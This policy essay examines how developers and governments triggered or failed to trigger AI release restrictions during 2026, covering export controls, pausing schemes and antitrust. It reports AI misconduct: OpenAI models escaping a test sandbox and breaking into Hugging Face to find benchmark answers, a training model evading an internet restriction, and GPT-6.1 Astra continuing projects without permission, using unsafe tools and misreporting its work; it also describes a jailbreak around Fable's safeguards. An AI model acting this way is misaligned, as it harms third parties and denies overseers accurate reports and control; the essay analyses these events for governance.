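In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The president had already signed Order 14409, but agencies had not finished the review framework it called for.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
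| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls after 18 days |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access, 19 days after suspending it |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public, 13 days after the preview began |
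| August 3 | The White House announces that the framework is complete |

Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so the threshold for Mythos 5 came from the company's compliance framework, which has two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods. In its June system card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but chose to add safeguards because the model had scored so well. Fable 5 is the same model with classifiers that send suspicious cyber requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

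The Commerce Department appears to have reached two opposite decisions within days. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites people who said that agencies in the department had tested Fable and approved it for launch. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable or another of its models. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out all users.

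Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* describes a copy of the letter, which cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends such private letters to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that none had been this broad. This letter covered every foreigner rather than particular recipients, as earlier ones had.

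A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, apparently prompted the government's order. If so, the order responded to a weakness in the safeguards, while Anthropic's tiers describe what a model can do with its safeguards off. Neither Anthropic nor the government had published how serious such a weakness must be to justify a recall.

### Was the Anthropic order a false alarm?

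Anthropic's evidence suggests that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. With the Amazon technique, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government could repeat the comparison. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Irish Times that officials should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. The order didn't apply to OpenAI's leading models.

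There is still a case for the government's caution. On ExploitBench, a test of turning browser flaws into attacks, Mythos 5, the model behind Fable's safeguards, achieved 78% of the available steps, while Opus 4.8, the model users normally reached on cyber tasks, achieved 40%. A jailbreak that worked across many tasks would have given the public a large jump in hacking ability, and officials might not have known at first how far this one reached. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. If so, the trigger was partly the company's conduct, which no test of the model could have predicted.

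The jailbreak is a weaker explanation for the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards for the partners who used that model, so a way around Fable's safeguards changed nothing for them.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick referred to the company's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. The quoted passage includes no score or test the models had to pass.

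On the public evidence, the alarm over this jailbreak looks false, although a short pause to check would have been reasonable. The clearer problem was confusion over who had the authority to decide. One part of Commerce had reportedly approved the launch before the secretary stopped it, and no rule set out what evidence could overturn that approval. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

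Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they let an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many tasks they work for, how little effort they need and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score near the bottom on the first of these. This scale would supply the indicator that was missing in June, but a government would still have to choose the score that justifies a recall.

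### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI rated its flagship GPT-5.6 model, Sol, as High for both cyber and biological risk. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company rated Sol below Critical for cyber because it had found bugs and parts of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. Those ratings allowed a public release with safeguards.

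Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company shared the names of proposed customers and the government gave feedback. De Mooy wrote that about 100 organisations had access to models under such arrangements by August, and that no one had published the criteria for choosing them.

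After CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, did more testing, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The denial matches the text of Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing. But it meant that nobody in government took responsibility for the delay OpenAI's customers faced, so there was no decision to explain or appeal.

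This was a mild case of conflicting instructions. OpenAI's framework allowed a broad release, and the White House wanted a narrow one. The order's 30-day limit didn't resolve the conflict. De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the 30 days started, what could justify an extension or what would happen when they ended.

The delay may still have been worthwhile. OpenAI gave the limits of its own tests as one reason for a phased release, and Roytburg and Nolan report that the company planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the public launch. Without CAISI's results, outsiders can't tell whether the government prevented a dangerous release or held up a safe one.

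### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI internally tested its models' hacking ability with their usual cyber safeguards off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to the test. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents involved ran an internal research model and the rest ran Sol.

Hugging Face, the victim, responded first. It detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it on July 16 and, as The National (2026) reported, notified law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but in a letter to the company, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had failed to notice the activity for a week.

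California's incident law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had been hurt, so the clause on loss of control didn't apply. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion belongs to the clause on deceptive models, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. Even so, the deception clause could apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI.

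The federal review would not have helped even if its framework had been ready, because its timing depends on a planned release and OpenAI never intended to release the research model. The company did communicate with law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, but no published trigger required it to.

OpenAI was also slow to assess the event against its own thresholds. A month earlier it had rated Sol below Critical, and on July 28 it still planned to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework once the investigation was complete. By then it had already taken practical steps, including deactivating and encrypting the research model. Holland & Knight reports that it also paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and paused work on Astra, its next major model. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

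No government trigger required anyone to act in this case. The faults are that California's indicator depends on injury or catastrophic harm and the federal response depends on release. OpenAI's response came too late to protect Hugging Face. The contrast with June is hard to defend. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off access over a jailbreak with no known victims, but there was no reported order to restrict OpenAI's models after they broke into another company.

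OpenAI reacted faster to a smaller incident in September, when a model in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The public learned of the incident five days after it happened. Better monitoring shortened OpenAI's delay, but the laws still gave governments no earlier warning.

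### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI withheld the model because in tests it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

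GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up when a task became difficult, which may be part of the explanation. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

The "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was a standard for alignment, the degree to which a model acts as people intend. OpenAI has not published the level it requires. This standard is separate from the company's capability thresholds, none of which accounts for its decision. A model could score the same as its predecessor in every category of the Preparedness Framework and still be much more likely to exceed its instructions.

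Governments had no matching trigger, because none of their rules sets a threshold for this kind of conduct before release. This gap did no harm because OpenAI stopped the release itself. But if the company had quietly relaxed its standard and gone ahead with the release, officials would have had no rule to enforce, and outsiders might not have known about the change.

The UK AI Security Institute had found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. So a government body could already measure something close to the conduct that worried OpenAI. The main obstacle was that, as with its other tests, Britain had not set a level that requires a response.

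A model that ignores the limits of a task might do so on its developer's own network as well as on a customer's. For incidents like the one in July, the alignment test that OpenAI now requires before internal use therefore matters more than the release decision, and governments have no equivalent test.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

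Neither company's cyber threshold clearly covers a discovery like this. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's Tier 2 both describe attacks on computer systems. A flaw in the mathematics that many systems rely on could be more serious than any single attack, but it might not count until someone turns it into a working attack. The federal review doesn't fit well either, because anyone who learns the method can use it, even if the company never releases the model that discovered it.

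Governments acted anyway. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks on December 2 to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, and that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the finding. The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

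The joint statement did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The NSA may have asked for a halt while the companies carried on, or they may have compromised by letting a small team continue the work. The public evidence doesn't settle which, and no published rule gives the NSA the power to order a pause or sets out how the companies should respond to such a request.

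The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument. The argument for a pause is that replacing encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to the newer standards, but only to the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably be slower. During that period, keeping the methods secret seems more valuable than stopping all research, some of which could help defenders.

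This case is also the best evidence that people can respond well without a formal trigger. Two developers recognised a danger and told the government before telling the public. But their response depended on goodwill, and a third developer that found the same weaknesses might publish them.

### Can different triggers be an advantage?

Having more than one safeguard means accepting some mismatches. A developer and a government that use different tests are less likely to overlook the same danger. If both rely on a single trigger, one flaw in it can cause both to miss the danger.

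This benefit is larger when the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer's test and an agency's test each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, both tests miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If half of each test's misses come from a shared flaw, such as a token limit that cuts off the longest tasks, both miss just over 5%. If the two organisations rely on the same results from a single test, they miss the full 10%.

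The July incident shows how a shared test could fail. The models were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created with OpenAI and other leading developers. If every developer and agency used the same test, a model that obtained the answers could get a misleading score from all of them. A shared test that becomes too easy also stops being useful to everyone at the same time, and a model that learns to recognise the test and hide its abilities can deceive everyone who relies on it.

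A common trigger would also spread false alarms across the industry, so a badly chosen one could do far more damage than a single badly chosen order. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, customers could still use OpenAI's. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt every new release.

However, adding triggers also adds false alarms. If two tests each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, independently of each other, and either result is enough to stop a release, developers will have to hold back 19% of harmless models. Those mistakes also affect customers. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now build on these models, and that the June shutdown affected every customer that depended on Anthropic's.

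The redundancy argument also holds only if both triggers cover the same danger. Several of the 2026 failures did not involve a useful difference between tests. California and the federal government had different rules in July, but the incident fell outside both, so having two rules was no better than having one. Commerce's two June decisions about Fable might have been useful as two opinions if the department had explained why the later one differed. Without that explanation, Anthropic had contradictory instructions and other developers had little idea how to avoid the same treatment.

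The case for redundancy is strong for tests and the people who run them, but much weaker for definitions and authority. An agency can use a different, secret hacking test and still agree with the developer on what danger they are looking for, what counts as crossing the threshold, and whose decision prevails when their results disagree.

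## Agreeing on thresholds among developers

Developers could settle some of these definitions among themselves, without waiting for a government. But a developer with a stricter threshold than its rivals bears the losses alone. While it holds a model back to add safeguards, it loses customers, revenue and the model's help with its own research, and most of the safety benefit goes to everyone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. If every developer waited six weeks, the gaps would stay the same.

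Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating although both would do better if both cooperated. In an invented example, two equal developers earn $50 billion each if both release a model now. If only one waits to add safeguards, it earns $30 billion and its rival earns $70 billion. If both wait, they earn $48 billion each. Every release without safeguards also costs each company $10 billion in expected accidents and lost trust. The table shows each company's net earnings in billions of dollars.

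| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 48, B 48 | A 20, B 60 |
| A releases | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

A is better off releasing whatever B does (60 instead of 48, or 30 instead of 20). The same is true of B, so both release and get 30, when they could each have had 48 by waiting. A common floor with a penalty of more than $12 billion for breaking it would reverse this, making waiting the better choice whatever the other company did. The penalty could be a fine or lost contracts. However, the floor protects a developer only against rivals who are bound by it, and a developer that wants to be stricter than the floor still bears the cost of the difference.

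David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks the incentives already favour caution. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. Sacks argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, that they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid unpredictable models. In the example, a company that expected to lose more than $12 billion from liability and lost customers would wait even without an agreement.

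Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI voluntarily withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced a six-week delay to its next model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. However, one morning's share price is weak evidence, and both companies were near the front. Customers also can't see how developers use models internally, so they put little pressure on developers to slow down automated AI research.

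### From shared words to a joint pause

Developers can cooperate to different degrees, and each step down this table leaves them less freedom.

| Form of cooperation | What developers agree on | What each still decides alone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and tests | Terms and methods | Levels, safeguards and release dates | Under way, with many differences left |
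| Sharing results | What to tell each other about risks and safeguards | How to respond | Voluntary |
| Common floor | A minimum threshold and response | Anything stricter | Proposed |
| Joint pause | When everyone stops and restarts | Very little | Proposed |

The Frontier Model Forum has mostly worked on the first two. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of threshold that developers' frameworks call by many names. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without extra safeguards, as CB-1 does. An "acceptable deployment threshold" is met when the safeguards are good enough to release the model anyway. A model can cross the first and still meet the second, so an official who hears that a model has "crossed a threshold" needs to know which kind.

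The Forum found that its members broadly agreed on which dangers to cover but not on what to compare a model with. A fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals take fewer precautions, while a moving one allows the gradual build-up of danger described earlier, which the Forum calls "risk creep". One suggestion was for every developer to be at least as strict as the industry currently is, and to share enough about its safeguards for others to match them. This would stop one company from being less strict than the rest, but it wouldn't stop them all from lowering their standards together. Both this approach and marginal-risk clauses depend on developers knowing about each other's safeguards.

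Developers could adopt a common floor through the Forum or through the group that signed the September White House Accord, which agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Neither group includes every developer. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signers as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Only four of the six members that the Forum listed in 2025 signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon are in the Forum but did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting.

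### How a coordinated pause would work

The most detailed plan for a joint pause dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model "fails", meaning that it has such a capability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to any already released, and publishes no related research.
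3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
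|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody in particular; results are public | Nobody; public pressure only | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

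"Coordinated Pausing" considers a mutual auditor the most promising version of its scheme in the short run, because the auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every model and be less biased than the developers. In the long run, the paper favors a legal requirement to pause, the only version in which a democratic government takes part in the decision. As an intermediate step, the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership.

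In every version of this scheme, it is hard to decide which models count as "similar". When OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical cyber level, the scheme would have required Anthropic and Google to determine whether any of their models were similar to Astra. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or compute, but competitors keep most of those details secret. Comparing test scores would be more practical, but developers would again have to agree on a test.

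False alarms also stop each developer more often, because one failed test stops everyone. Suppose five developers each test a harmless model, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A leading company could also raise a false alarm on purpose to hold back its rivals, and if developers used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up.

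A pause may also achieve less than it seems to. Developers could keep improving their algorithms on small models, then advance suddenly when large training runs restart. Some safety research also makes models more capable. If a contract enforces the pause, a developer that stands to earn enough can pay the penalty and continue. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting compute during a pause and tying penalties to revenue, but they acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect.

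OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident roughly matched the second step of this scheme, but no agreement required any other developer to take the third step.

### What developers proposed in 2026

On July 28, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not ask for a pause. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers. Nearly a quarter of the signers in an early copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), were anonymous.

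Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories with differing views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The signatures therefore show wide support for having the option to slow down, but much less support for any particular way of doing it.

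Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offered a more specific plan on September 12. The reasons given were the speed-up in automated research and the Hugging Face incident. Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful. The plan has three steps:

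1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Developers would set common thresholds in the second step. Holland & Knight says they might agree that a model with capability X must pass alignment checks Y and Z before anyone develops or deploys it further. Several companies would be making this if-then commitment together. They might also limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

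Other chief executives responded within hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address the danger that worried Amodei most, because a developer can use a withheld model to build the next one. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leadership dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

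### The waiting period

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for a law. One would limit how fast AI systems can build their successors by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety work. It has also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and may delay it further.

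The length of the wait matters more as research gets faster. If each new model has to sit out the waiting period before it works on its successor, the wait sets a maximum number of generations per year, even if training takes no time at all:

- 14 days: 365 ÷ 14 ≈ 26 generations
- 60 days: 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6 generations
- 90 days: 365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4 generations

No company is close to releasing 26 generations a year, so Anthropic's rule gives people two weeks to study a model but sets almost no limit on the pace of new generations. The longer waits would limit that pace, though less strictly than these figures suggest, because developers could keep using older models in the meantime. Under Anthropic's rule, Anthropic also decides which models "advance the frontier".

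Other developers spoke out at about the same time, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said he saw "no path forward without regulation".

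Few of the year's proposals bind anyone, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Who | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Voluntary commitments; Anthropic has begun |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | In effect, voluntary |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | Under way, voluntary |
| Internal controls and outside audits | Six signers of the Accord | Signed, but not legally enforceable |
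| 60- to 90-day wait | Amodei | Proposal for a law |
| Joint limits on progress | Amodei, Altman and Brockman | Proposals with no agreed levels |
| Tools for pacing | July signers | Request to the US government |
| Global pact | Hassabis, among others | Statement of support |

Even the commitments developers have made are weaker than they sound. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the developers for giving evaluators access but finds that it falls short of the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Every commitment in force is one that a company made for itself or can leave without breaking a law, and none is a capability threshold that two developers have agreed to share.

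### The objection that this is regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules that suit them and keep competitors out. The argument is that fixed costs burden small companies more. A team of evaluators that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% at a start-up that earns $50 million. Sacks was thinking particularly of the many small, custom models that businesses now build.

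This is a good reason to apply expensive duties only above a capability threshold, which most custom models would not reach. Checking whether a model reaches it can be cheap, as with The Last Ones. A small model that crossed the threshold would be a harder case, but it would pose a real danger whatever the size of the company. The objection is stronger against a rule that requires every developer to host evaluators or prepare long risk reports.

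Critics also question who would do the checking. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about automated research, so the connection hasn't made it a reliable ally of the company. But an auditor with the power to stop several companies would need to be acceptable to all of them, and METR already has opponents in government.

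Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition encourages companies to cut corners, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A joint slowdown that keeps the gaps between companies the same also keeps the leader in front. This is a reason not to let the leader set the terms, though it doesn't make the danger any less real.

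### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", regardless of their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could regard a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If its only purpose was to restrict output, a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

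The rule of reason might not help much either, because courts applying it consider only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Developers who argue that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar case. An American exemption would also not be enough for companies that operate in the EU, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

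Existing safe harbours give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. The main one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act would help developers who build a shared biology test or study alignment together, but it does not give them a general right to agree on how fast each will pursue its own research.

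Amodei therefore suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". A narrow waiver could answer part of this criticism by covering safety tests and minimum safeguards but not prices, customers or release dates. But it would not cover a joint pause, the form of cooperation that most needs a waiver.

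The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. On that reasoning, the options rank roughly as follows, though a court could see some of them differently.

| Form of cooperation | Likely antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
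| Each developer sets a threshold alone | Low | There is no agreement |
| Embedded evaluators | Low | Rivals don't need to coordinate |
| Shared tests and joint safety research | Fairly low | Each keeps its own timetable |
| Sharing test results | Depends on the details | Results may reveal commercial plans |
| Common floor for safeguards | Uncertain | It sets a safety standard but may delay products |
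| Joint limits on compute or a joint pause | High | Competitors restrict output together |

Alaga and Schuett suggest that a mutual auditor could reduce the antitrust risk, because developers would sign separate contracts and never discuss a pause with each other. They stress that they are not antitrust experts, and this arrangement may offer less protection than it seems to. Courts can find a conspiracy among competitors who deal only with the same middleman, if each joins on the understanding that the others will too. A developer would be very unlikely to agree to pause without that understanding.

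The risk is much lower if a legislature sets the limit, because the companies are then obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Amodei also favors regulation because it covers developers who are unwilling to cooperate. In the two-developer example, regulation would supply the penalty that makes waiting worthwhile.

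## Building one sequence of triggers for developers and governments

Laws that limit AI developers are hard to time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice, says that rules made too early may entrench policies that don't work, while rules made too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. A sequence of triggers makes the timing easier because its early steps can be light enough to justify on weak evidence, and the more burdensome steps can require strong evidence.

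### Placing the levels

Four levels of response would cover most dangers. The first is notification, where the developer tells an agency what it has found. The second is joint testing, where an outside assessor tests the model alongside the developer. The third is required safeguards, where the developer must have specific protections in place before it releases the model or uses it more widely. The last is a halt, where the developer stops release, further training or internal use until it meets stated conditions.

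It helps to work downwards from the top. A halt belongs at the capability for which no available safeguards are good enough. Notification then has to come early enough for people to act before a model gets from one level to the other, so

gap = rate of progress × (time to detect + time to decide + time to respond)

For example, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If detecting, deciding and responding take 30 days in total, the gap is 14 × 30/365, or about 1.2 points.

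| Total time needed | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap if progress is five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 17.3 points |
| 180 days | 6.9 points | 34.5 points |

A real system would test for the particular danger rather than use a general index. But the calculation shows that slow institutions need early warnings, and faster progress makes delay much more harmful. Thirty days is probably optimistic. The Commerce Department and Anthropic took 18 days to resolve a dispute over a single jailbreak, and a new danger might need safeguards that nobody has built yet.

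The gap also has to allow for measurement error. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, could have been 4.4 points better than its score on Epoch AI's index. Adding that to the 90-day gap of 3.5 points gives about 8 points. Progress also comes in jumps. If the two levels were only 3.5 points apart, a jump as large as Claude Fable 5.2's 5 points could carry a model past both at once.

Developers therefore need to notify governments before a model is finished. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that companies notify the government before a large training run begins. Over time, regulators could also ask for a risk assessment at that point, and eventually require approval. Developers could also repeat the relevant tests during training and report a forecast.

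On some scales, the gap between the notification and halt levels is a ratio. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put the doubling time of AI's cyber capabilities at five months. Suppose the halt level is an attack that would take a human expert 20 hours, and the length of attack a model can manage doubles at that rate. In three months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(3/5), or about 1.5, so notification three months before the halt level belongs at about 13 hours. If progress were five times faster, the length would double every month and grow eightfold in three months, so notification would have to come at 2.5 hours.

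The simpler skills that a dangerous ability depends on can also give early warning. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) calls these skills "precursory capabilities" and proposes that standards bodies such as ISO and the US agency NIST draw up a common list. The listed skills would replace developers' present thresholds, which reasonable people can interpret differently. They seem more useful as the lower levels of a sequence than as replacements, because a model might acquire them in an unexpected order and a government would still need to say which final ability it wants to prevent.

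### Who sets the level, who measures and who decides

Order 14409 makes the NSA responsible for setting the threshold, leading the tests and deciding which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists proposes moving the testing to federally funded research centres. Its proposal is based on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, where independent assessors do the testing and officials make the final decision.

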